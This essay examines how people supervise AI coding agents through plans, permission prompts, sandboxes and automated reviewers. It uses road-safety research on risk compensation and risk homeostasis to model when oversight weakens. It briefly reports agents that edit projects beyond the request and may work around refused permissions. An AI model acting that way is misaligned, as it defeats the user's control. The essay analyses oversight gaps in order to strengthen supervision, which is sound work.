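# Risk compensation and perceived stakes in how people supervise AI agents

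## How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions as well as producing text. It may run commands, edit files or send messages. Researchers have not settled on a definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) adds that an agent plans its own steps towards a user's goal, which rules out software that only completes a line of code.

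The person who hands over the task is often the last check on what the agent does. Agents misread requests, delete the wrong files and sometimes go beyond what the user asked for. Whether anyone notices in time depends on how carefully that person supervises. People may take less care because they are tired, because the agent has seldom failed, or because they feel better protected. This last response is called risk compensation. Where it occurs, a new safeguard improves safety less than its designers expected.

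Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls (single actions by an agent) that Anthropic sampled from its public API.

### One task from start to finish

A developer might type "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tests are short programs that check whether software does what it should. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run, in which the agent runs the tests to see which fail, reads the error messages, finds, reads and edits the relevant source files, and runs the tests again. The agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, and a larger job can take dozens of actions.

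Developers can first act by setting limits before the agent starts work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee described listing in advance the directories the agent may not touch and the commands it may not use.

Developers can also put their effort into the plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects and had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. One wrote a plan that covered the situation, the criteria for success and the points to be careful about. Operators of older automation, such as autopilots and industrial robots, made a plan and then translated it into commands, but with coding agents the plan itself often serves as the command. One participant said that the agent fills any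 gaps in the plan by guessing.

Some agents draft a plan for the developer to accept or reject. Claude Code users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to allow a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people review plans more carefully. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

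Limits set in advance control what an agent can access, but an agent can stay within them and still do more than the user wants. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed other projects too.

While working, the agent may show the developer permission prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action before it runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code stops for permission before most actions that edit files, access the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In the example, a prompt would normally appear before the first test run and again before an edit. If the developer refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. A practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several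 requests during a debugging session, saw the agent continue another way, and could not tell whether it was respecting the refusals.

The developer can watch and interrupt the agent between prompts. Pressing the escape key in Claude Code cancels the running action. The developer can also type a correction while the agent keeps working, and it takes effect before the agent's next step. But long runs do not hold a supervisor's attention, and Park and colleagues found that developers treated waiting as a separate stage from monitoring. One participant used the time to plan and hand out further work, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

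Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common cause, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Review is the last chance to catch a mistake. The developer reads the changed lines, reruns the tests or tries out the feature, and then either gives the agent a new instruction or fixes the fault by hand. Some developers also write the lesson into a file that the agent loads for later tasks. Review works well for mistakes that someone can undo. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so a bad edit is usually easy to reverse, but Anthropic warns that this cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases. If an agent wipes a live database, review comes too late, and only the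 earlier stages could have prevented the damage.

People combine several ways of supervising agents. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about oversight, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, 52% said they check the result at the end, and about half said they set limits beforehand. About 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could give several answers, and the figures are self-reported.

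### Ways to have fewer prompts

Approval prompts delay work, and vendors offer several ways to reduce them. Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent act without asking the person each time, either for one kind of command or for nearly everything. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach or damage, so routine commands can run there without a prompt. Sandboxing and auto-approve are separate controls. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, explains that the sandbox sets the technical boundary and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. An automated reviewer is a second AI model that evaluates proposed actions in the person's place and blocks those it rates too risky.

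Automated review is now standard in some of these products. In August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions. Previously, users approved actions one by one unless they changed the settings. People who keep the new default supervise mostly by setting limits, interrupting the agent and reviewing its work.

### Feeling careful, checking and catching

The catch rate, the measure that matters for safety, is the share of harmful or faulty agent actions that a supervisor notices and stops or corrects. If an agent takes ten harmful actions and the supervisor stops four, the catch rate is 40%. Nobody can calculate it in ordinary work, because unnoticed mistakes aren't counted.

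Experimenters can plant faults to measure how often people catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have thought that little could go wrong. Anthropic also published the figure as part of its case for automated review. Both facts are reasons not to apply the rate to other settings, though the experiment does measure the relevant behavior, whether people stop a dangerous command.

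The approval rate is easier to record but much less informative. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But a better supervisor can have a higher approval rate than a worse one. If 3 requests in every 1,000 are harmful, a perfect supervisor would refuse only those three and approve 99.7% of the total. Someone who refused 30 of the 1,000 at random would approve 97% and catch, on average, 3% of the harmful requests.

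A supervisor's sense of having been careful is also easy to mistake for a high catch rate, and so is the visible work of checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, give each its own name:

- Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work.
- Behavioural oversight is what they observably do to find or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, running extra tests or questioning the agent.
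- Effective oversight means that their evaluation found the fault and put it right.

In the programming experiment behind these definitions, participants made extra checks on 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect but resolved only 28 of the defects.

A person can review every permission prompt and still be unable to catch a harmful action. Suppose an agent makes twenty requests while setting up a project. Nineteen are to list folders, read files or run tests, and one is to run a script with `python3 setup.py`. The developer reads and approves all twenty. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, a prompt like this looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the script deletes the wrong folder, the developer may feel careful and the log will show twenty human decisions, but the developer could not have caught the deletion without opening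 the script.

In commercial products, reading an approval prompt often has the same result as clicking through without reading it. Most of these prompts show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, identifies as the format that gives users the least information.

### Checking less without supervising worse

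If twenty approvals can amount to no supervision, then someone who answers fewer prompts has not necessarily become a worse supervisor. For permission prompts, the catch rate is the product of two shares:

catch rate = (share of harmful actions that reach the person) × (share of those that the person refuses)

Suppose an agent performs 200 actions, two of them harmful. A supervisor who skims all 200 prompts might have a 15% chance of refusing each harmful one. If auto-approve passes 180 of the harmless actions, the supervisor has only 20 prompts left and might read them closely enough to raise that chance to 60%. The catch rate has then quadrupled with a tenth as many checks. If auto-approve also passes one of the two harmful actions, the catch rate is 30%, still double the original, and if it passes both, the catch rate is zero.

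These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the case for fewer prompts depends on the skipped actions being mostly harmless and on the person spending the saved attention on the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a simulation that assumes the reviewer tires. Referring every action to the reviewer lets more danger through than referring a selection.

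*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that letting commands run inside a sandbox without approval cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The figure does not measure whether users read the remaining 16% any more closely.

Usage records offer some support for the benign reading. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often than newcomers but also interrupt more often. It concluded that experienced users were changing how they supervised, not necessarily giving up supervision. That is plausible, but interruptions only measure what users do to supervise. The records do not count the harmful actions that users missed, so they cannot show whether users caught a larger or smaller share of harmful actions.

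### Four conditions that may reduce checking

Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study describe checking less when perceived stakes are low, meaning they believe little could be lost if the agent gets a task or action wrong, and when they are tired, including from too many prompts. They also check less when another safeguard, such as a sandbox, protects against serious damage, and when the agent has a long run of success.

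People check agents' work less for different reasons, and the likely harm varies too. A developer who skips a check on a throwaway script may have judged the risk correctly. A developer answering the hundredth prompt of the day may have stopped reading the prompts without noticing. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake. A month without failures may be good evidence about routine work but poor evidence about an unfamiliar task.

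The conditions often occur together. A developer working late on a hobby project, inside a sandbox, with an agent that has not failed for weeks, meets all four. If that developer stops reading the prompts, an observer cannot tell from the lapse alone which condition caused it.

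## What risk compensation is and when it cancels a safeguard

Risk compensation means taking more risk or less care because one feels better protected. A developer who moves an agent into a sandbox and then stops reading its commands is compensating if they stopped because the sandbox made them feel safer, but not if they stopped out of boredom.

Engineers often estimate a safeguard's benefit by assuming that people will behave as they did before. The offset is the share of that expected benefit lost because people change their behaviour. If a redesigned road is expected to prevent 100 injuries a year but prevents only 70 because drivers speed up, the offset is 30%. At 100% the safeguard makes no difference to safety, and above 100% it leaves people less safe than they were.

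### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

Most of the early research was about cars. US rules in the 1960s required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Lave and Weber suggested in 1970 that drivers might respond to new safety features by driving faster, and the economist Sam Peltzman tested the idea in 1975.

Vrolix's (2006) literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, sets out Peltzman's reasoning. Drivers want safety, but they also want what Peltzman called driving intensity, such as speed and thrills, and more of one means less of the other. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly, so driving fast becomes less risky. People tend to buy more of something when its price falls, and by the same logic drivers should speed up. The theory does not predict by how much,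 so drivers might keep most of the added safety or lose all of it.

Peltzman used accident records from before the rules to project the death rate without them. The actual rate was no lower. Pedestrian deaths and property damage had both risen, as one would expect if drivers in safer cars crashed more often but survived more of their crashes. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced highway deaths. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, also published in 1975, Peltzman drew the milder conclusion that drivers were probably taking somewhat more risk.

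The weak point was the projection of how many people would have died without the rules, which nobody can observe and which varies between models. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejected the model, its assumptions and the choice of data. Robertson changed the model to account for motorcycles and found that regulation had reduced deaths. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

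Other economists found a partial offset. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the records to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of truck traffic. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. In *Buckle up or slow down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) judged the offset large enough to matter, though their estimate was imprecise.

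In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chris Strong, Peltzman called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said that critics dispute the size of the offset, not the theory. This is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson found no empirical support for the theory either.

### The offset for seat belts and helmets

Seat belts allow a fairly direct test of risk compensation. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths should rise among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car. Several early studies found this pattern. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. According to Vrolix, Harvey and Durbin would not rule out other causes.

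Even if seat belts caused all of such a rise in deaths among people outside cars, it would offset only a modest share of the lives saved, because far more people die inside cars. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 others died on US roads each year in the 1980s and 1990s. An 8% fall in occupant deaths, roughly what one American study attributed to belt laws, would save 2,800 lives a year. A 10% rise in the other deaths would add 500, or 18% of the number saved.

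Later work casts doubt on the rise itself. People are more likely to wear seat belts when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can increase together even if belts don't make anyone drive less carefully. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used the dates when US states passed belt laws, because the laws changed belt use for reasons unrelated to how dangerous drivers thought the road was. They found that deaths among occupants fell and deaths among non-occupants showed no statistically significant rise.

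Cohen and Einav found that seat belts saved fewer lives than officials expected. They estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government estimated 5,536. If careless driving explained the whole shortfall, it would have cancelled 46% to 73% of the expected savings. But careless driving should also have killed more pedestrians, which they did not find, so other explanations probably account for much of the shortfall. For example, the people who start wearing belts last may differ from those who started first.

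The result held up when Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. They found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Their main analysis showed no increase in deaths outside cars. A few alternative versions did show one, mostly those that gave more weight to populous states, so the evidence does not exclude some compensation.

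In the most recent critique, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) point out that crash tests and police crash reports suggest seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find reductions of around 10%. They attribute the gap to compensation and to selection. Cautious people are more likely to wear belts, so comparing belted and unbelted drivers partly measures caution.

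Both explanations are plausible, but their effects are smaller than the gap suggests. The state-level studies rely on belt laws, which change the habits of only some drivers. Cohen and Einav estimate that stricter laws raise belt use by about 22 percentage points. If use rises from 30% to 52%, and belts prevent 45% of deaths among people who wear them, occupant deaths fall by about 11% even if nobody drives differently. A measured reduction near 10% is therefore weak evidence of a large offset.

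Experiments can show the change in behaviour directly. In a go-kart study, drivers who first drove without a belt went faster once they put one on. Researchers in the Netherlands asked people who never wore belts to wear them on real roads, and these drivers also sped up and followed other cars more closely. One of the go-kart researchers writes in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* that risk compensation is real but doesn't negate the benefits of protection. Neither experiment measured injuries, so neither can show how much of a belt's protection the riskier driving cancels.

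The evidence on bicycle helmets is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) reviews one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries and that evidence of harmful side effects was limited. In a French trial with 587 cyclists, men rode 2.4 km/h faster with a helmet, an increase the researchers thought too small to cancel the protection.

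In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave some participants a helmet and others a baseball cap, and told them the headgear was just a mount for an eye-tracking camera. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the helmet could not have protected them. If the result holds outside the laboratory, feeling protected against one danger may make people less careful about others.

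Complete offsets are rare but do occur. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety improvements between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to use added safety to drive faster. Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that people adjust their behavior until their risk returns to a level they accept, so that compensation is normally complete in the long run. Its supporters often cite a fleet of Munich taxis whose crash rate did not fall with anti-lock brakes.

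### A model of how much to check

Peltzman's reasoning carries over to people who supervise agents. They want to catch harmful actions, but they also want to get on with other work. A simple model shows the trade-off. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. For each action, a supervisor chooses the amount of effort, e, that minimises

p × m × L × (1 − h(e)) + c × e

where

- p is the chance that the action is harmful,
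- m is the share of harmful actions that other safeguards miss (1 if there are none),
- L is the loss the supervisor cares about,
- h(e) is the catch rate at effort e, and
- c is the cost of a unit of effort.

The first part of the formula is the expected loss from harm that nobody stops, and the second is the cost of checking. More effort raises the catch rate, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. The supervisor should keep adding effort until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

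p × m × L × h′(e) = c

Here h′(e) is the increase in the catch rate from a little more effort. If p, m or L falls, or c rises, the last bit of effort is no longer worth making, so the supervisor cuts back to a point where effort makes more difference. If even the first bit of effort isn't worth making, the supervisor stops checking.

Suppose 1 action in 100 is harmful and a harmful action costs $1,000, so the expected loss without checks is $10 per action. The supervisor can skip the check, glance at the action, or read it carefully. The table gives the total cost of each choice in three situations: with no other safeguard, with an automated reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions, and with no reviewer and a tired supervisor whose effort costs 2.5 times as much.

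| Choice | Catch rate | Normal cost of effort | Total, no reviewer | Total, with reviewer | Total, no reviewer, tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | $0 | $10.00 | $1.70 | $10.00 |
| Glance | 20% | $0.25 | $8.25 | $1.61 | $8.63 |
| Careful reading | 60% | $2.00 | $6.00 | $2.68 | $9.00 |

Careful reading has the lowest total cost when nothing else protects the supervisor. With the reviewer in place, the remaining expected harm is only $1.70 per action, less than the $2.00 it costs to read carefully, so a glance becomes the best choice. The same happens without a reviewer if only $170 is at stake, because only the product of p, m and L matters. Tiredness also makes a glance the best choice, even though the danger is unchanged.

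The supervisor in this example is reasonable to relax. The total cost falls from $6.00 to $1.61, and the expected loss falls from $4.00 to $1.36. Continuing to read carefully would have cut the expected loss to $0.68, but the effort would have cost $2.00. Relaxing is a mistake if the supervisor overrates the reviewer, or if L leaves out losses that fall on other people, such as customers whose data an agent leaks, who are in much the same position as Peltzman's pedestrians.

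### Other reasons for checking less

Several other changes can look like risk compensation. They correspond to different parts of the model, and they call for different remedies.

Moral hazard arises when someone takes less care because another party will bear the loss. The term comes from insurance, where the insurer cannot see how careful a policyholder is. A freelancer might let an agent work unwatched on a client's database because the client would pay for any damage. In the model, L is low for the freelancer although the full loss is high. Vrolix uses "moral hazard" and "risk compensation" interchangeably when reviewing the evidence, and they overlap, since insurance is a form of protection. But liability would raise L for the freelancer, while it would make no difference to a developer who already bears the whole loss and trusts a sandbox too much.

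Complacency means checking automation too little because it has seldom failed. After three months without a bad change, a developer might start to accept an agent's code without running the tests. The developer's estimate of p has fallen even though no one has added a safeguard. This is complacency only if the estimate has fallen further than the agent's record supports, as it would have on unfamiliar work.

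Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. A developer who has stopped reading prompts may still believe that a bad command could do serious damage. The model fits this case badly because the developer has not decided to put in less effort.

Sensible reallocation means moving effort from actions where a check achieves little to actions where it achieves more. For example, a developer might let an agent run tests in a sandbox without approval prompts and use the time saved to review a change to a live database.

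Removing the protection would help distinguish risk compensation from habit. Suppose a company tells its developers that the sandbox will be off for a week. Those who had been compensating should start reading commands again, while those who approve prompts by habit may well carry on as before. A redesigned prompt might do the reverse, changing how the habitual approvers behave but not the compensators.

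### How much of the benefit disappears

Imagine that an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and its supervisor stops 60, so 40 get through. The company then adds an automated reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions. Studies of coding agents have measured rates close to both. If the supervisor stays as careful as before, the number that gets through is

100 × 0.17 × 0.40 = 6.8

The expected gain is therefore 33.2 fewer harmful actions. If the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20%, 13.6 get through. That is twice as many as with a careful supervisor, but about a third of the original 40. The offset is 6.8 of the expected 33.2, or about a fifth. If the supervisor stops checking altogether, 17 get through and the offset is 31%.

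Relaxing cannot cancel the whole benefit in this example, because the reviewer alone (83%) catches more than the supervisor did (60%). It can when the supervisor started with a catch rate of 83% or higher. The next table shows the result when supervisors with different starting catch rates stop checking once the reviewer is added. The lowest starting rate is the one Anthropic measured when it planted a dangerous command in testers' sessions.

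| Original catch rate | Harm let through before | With reviewer, same care | With reviewer, no checking | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 86.4 | 14.7 | 17 | 3% |
| 60% | 40 | 6.8 | 17 | 31% |
| 83% | 17 | 2.9 | 17 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.7 | 17 | 184% |

Relaxing adds little risk when a supervisor caught few problems to begin with. But if a supervisor who caught more than 83% of them stopped checking, the work would be more dangerous than it was before the reviewer was added. A safeguard can therefore greatly improve safety on average and still reduce it in the teams that had supervised best.

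People can also use added safety to delegate more, much as Peltzman's drivers used it to drive faster. Even if the supervisor's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the safeguard still lowers each harmful attempt's chance of getting through from 40% to 13.6%. Total harm returns to its old level if harmful attempts increase to about 2.9 times their old number. A developer who goes from one agent to three on similar work would reach that point, but would also get more work done, so harm per finished task would still be lower.

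These figures assume that the reviewer and the supervisor miss harmful actions independently, that is, that the reviewer catches 83% of harmful actions whether or not the supervisor would miss them. But both may miss the same actions. An unopened setup script, for instance, may look harmless to both a person and a model. In the extreme case, the supervisor would also miss all 17 actions that the reviewer misses. Then 17 get through even with a careful supervisor, the reviewer's gain is 23 instead of 33.2, and no more get through if the supervisor relaxes.

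At the other extreme, the supervisor would have caught all 17 of those. The supervisor and the other safeguard would together stop all 40 actions if both worked carefully, but 17 get through if the supervisor stops checking, an offset of 43%. A supervisor's care therefore matters most when they can recognise the harm that the other safeguard misses.

The average also hides differences between kinds of harm. A sandbox may block all damage outside a project folder and none inside it. Inside the folder, m is still 1, so if a supervisor's catch rate there falls from 60% to 20%, 80 of every 100 harmful actions get through instead of 40. Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment is one reason to think this could happen.

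### Hedlund's conditions, applied to a sandbox

The arithmetic shows how much relaxing reduces safety, but not how likely people are to relax. In a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the evidence that people "use up" added safety by taking more risks, and proposed four conditions for judging when they will: visibility, effect, motivation and control. According to Vrolix's summary, people should not compensate if any one of these is absent.

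Visibility means people notice the safeguard. Developers have no reason to relax if their company runs its agents in a sandbox without telling them. A developer who switches the sandbox on and sees most of the prompts disappear will notice it at once. The go-kart result fits this condition because the drivers who sped up had just felt the difference between driving without a belt and with one. Gamble and Walker's result fits less well because their participants did not know they were wearing the helmet for protection, or that there was anything to be protected from.

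The safeguard must also affect the person, by changing either the task or how risky it feels. A sandbox that removes most permission prompts changes a developer's daily work. If it leaves every prompt in place, it can only change how safe the developer feels, and only if the developer understands what the sandbox does.

Driving research is an imperfect guide to the size of this effect. Several studies in Vrolix's review found more compensation for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that reduce injuries, possibly because drivers notice better brakes whenever they use them but don't notice an airbag until they crash. Oslo taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers without them. But *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that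 riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags as well as anti-lock brakes. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake, as an airbag does, but users notice the difference every day, as they would with better brakes.

Motivation is what the person gains by taking less care. Most developers gain time, and a deadline makes that time more valuable. A developer who reads an agent's code to learn how it works has a reason to keep reading even when there is a sandbox.

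Control is how far rules restrict the person's choices. People compensate less when they have little freedom to change what they do. A developer working alone can turn on auto-approve, start more agents or skip the final review. A company can limit that freedom by requiring a second person to review code before release, but it has much less control over how closely its developers pay attention. If its rules require a person to answer every prompt, a developer who feels safe inside the sandbox can still approve each request without reading it.

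## Risk homeostasis: the claim that people hold risk constant

Hedlund's conditions imply that how much people offset a safeguard depends on the safeguard. In 1982 Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed risk homeostasis, the theory that protection alone does not change the level of risk in the long run. If this were true of people who supervise agents, a company could keep adding sandboxes and automated reviewers and still have as many incidents as before.

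### Wilde's premises

The name comes from biology. A warm-blooded animal keeps its temperature steady by shivering when it is cold and sweating when it is hot, and Wilde proposed that people regulate risk in a similar way. The theory has three premises:

- People have a target level of risk, which is the amount they are willing to accept in return for what they gain.
- They perceive how much risk they currently face.
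- When the two differ, they become more or less careful until the two match.

Wilde derived the target level of risk from the expected benefits and drawbacks of risky and safe behaviour, so it need not reflect a taste for danger. For a driver, speeding saves time but may bring a fine, while careful driving may earn an insurance discount but takes longer. A developer who supervises an agent might weigh the time saved by skipping a review against having to repair any damage, and a reputation for careful work against the tedium of reading logs.

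A guard rail barely changes these benefits and drawbacks, so on Wilde's account drivers take more risks until they offset the safety it adds. A discount for accident-free years makes careful driving more rewarding and so lowers drivers' target level of risk. Wilde concluded that only measures that lower this target reduce losses in the long run.

Wilde, Robertson and Pless argue both sides in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*. Part of the case for the theory comes from countries that changed which side of the road people drive on. When Sweden switched to the right in 1967, motor insurance claims fell by 40%, then returned to normal over about six weeks. Deaths took about two years to return to their earlier level. Wilde argues that the switch made driving feel more dangerous than it was, so drivers took extra care until they learned the true risk. The figures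 also fit a simpler explanation, that people concentrate on an unfamiliar task and relax once they are used to it.

John Adams, a geographer at University College London, called the mechanism a "risk thermostat". In his account, everyone has a preferred level of risk, and people take more risk when they feel safer than that level and less when they feel less safe. Rewards and experience of accidents influence how much risk they take.

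In *Risk compensation deniers*, Adams (2007) quotes research for the British government's *Manual for Streets* that lists risk homeostasis among the most important variables to consider. Adams also links the idea to shared space, a street design that removes kerbs, signs and road markings so that drivers feel less certain and slow down. Some shared-space schemes have reduced casualties, which supports risk compensation but fits poorly with strict homeostasis, under which the gain should fade as drivers learn the true risk.

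### The Munich taxi study

The best-known field test of the theory used a fleet of Munich taxis. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) tested the prediction that these brakes would not reduce accidents, because they do not change how much risk drivers accept. The brakes had performed well in tests but were not yet common, so the researchers could compare cars with and without them.

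The researchers assigned drivers at random to the two kinds of taxi. This is the study's main strength, because cautious drivers could not choose the safer car. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, and measured acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

The taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often than the others. Some types of crash became less common and others more common, with no clear change overall. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the protection in some conditions. For example, drivers took less care on snow and ice, where the brakes did not help enough to justify it.

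Measured by the number of crashes, this is an offset of 100%, but that count treats a dented bumper and a death alike. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991), a review of how road users respond to safety changes, concluded that the crashes caused by riskier driving were less severe than those the brakes prevented. If so, the brakes reduced total harm, though by less than engineers expected. Wilde held instead that the crashes were about equally severe with and without the brakes.

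A single fleet is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. An earlier German analysis had predicted that anti-lock brakes would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. Suppose each half of a fleet would normally have 350 crashes of all kinds. A 10% reduction would prevent 35 crashes, but chance alone typically produces a gap of about 26 between the halves, so the researchers could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

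Some of the extra crashes may have happened because a car that stops sooner is easier to hit from behind, not because taxi drivers were careless. In crash records from five US states, anti-lock brakes cut the risk of running into the car ahead on wet roads by 32% and raised the risk of being hit from behind by 30%. These opposite effects could keep the total number of crashes steady even if drivers with the new brakes behaved as before.

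The behavioural data make carelessness a plausible part of the explanation, but they come from two to five years after the accidents. Taxi drivers may also be unusual, since a faster trip leaves time for another fare. The study is good evidence that people compensate for better brakes, but weak evidence that they always compensate completely.

### Safety measures that kept their benefits

Evans expressed the response to a safety measure with one number, f:

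actual change in safety = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

If f is 0, the measure works as expected. If f is −0.3, people have offset 30% of the benefit, so f is the offset with its sign reversed. Risk homeostasis requires f to be −1 for every measure that does not change the target.

Evans sorted 24 changes to roads, vehicles and rules by their effect and found results on both sides of −1. In one experiment, researchers varied how fast a car could accelerate and recorded the smallest gap in traffic its driver would accept. Faster acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, and drivers gave up 0.37 seconds of it, or 74%, by accepting shorter gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them but kept a larger margin against skidding.

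Painted pedestrian crossings appeared to be more dangerous than unpainted ones. Over five years, cars hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but each pedestrian's risk of being hit was still about twice as high there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer while drivers took no more care. The painted crossings may also have been in more dangerous places.

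For compulsory seat belts, Evans put f between −0.1 and 0.2. Belts would then lose at most a tenth of their expected benefit and might exceed it, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds the driver that crashes happen. Evidence from Canada fits this estimate. A law in Newfoundland raised belt use from 16% to 77%, while use in Nova Scotia, which had no law, barely changed. Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways after the law, and their other measured habits changed in much the same way as those of Nova Scotia drivers.

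There was a similar dispute over airbags. Wilde cited an article claiming that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rejected the conclusion that airbags were therefore ineffective.

The long-run record is the strongest evidence against the claim that people hold risk constant. US deaths per kilometre travelled were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde preferred to count deaths per hour or per head. He argued that distance is the wrong measure because a safer road may let people travel further for the same number of deaths. But deaths per hour could have stayed constant only if average speed had risen tenfold, for example from 30 to 300 km/h.

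Deaths per head have fallen too, by more than half in the United States between the 1960s and 2012. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* reports large reductions in deaths and injuries in Sweden and the United Kingdom over 40 years, both per head and per kilometre. These declines show that a society's level of road risk is not fixed, but they do not measure the effect of any one safeguard, because better medical care and less drunk driving may account for part of them.

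Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, accepted that road users can cancel a safety benefit completely but found that they do not often do so. He concluded that researchers should reject the theory.

### Whether evidence can refute the theory

Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, examined the seven cases in Evans's paper and argued that they did not justify rejecting risk homeostasis. Wilde wrote that some of the data were consistent with the theory and some were wrong.

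Defenders of the theory can also explain almost any fall in deaths by saying that the target level of risk fell. For example, people may have come to value their lives more as they grew richer. This could be true, but the explanation is circular if researchers infer the target from the death rate. They would take a steady death rate as evidence of an unchanged target and a falling rate as evidence of a lower one, so no result could count against the theory. Evans accused its defenders of reinterpreting it after each failure until it no longer had observable consequences.

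Adams was sympathetic to the theory but conceded much of this. In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, he called it "plausible but untestable", because nobody can measure target risk and no single index covers every kind of accident loss. He also warned against using accident statistics to measure danger. A road may have few accidents because it is so dangerous that parents keep their children away from it. Similarly, an agent with few recorded incidents may be safe, or it may have a very careful supervisor.

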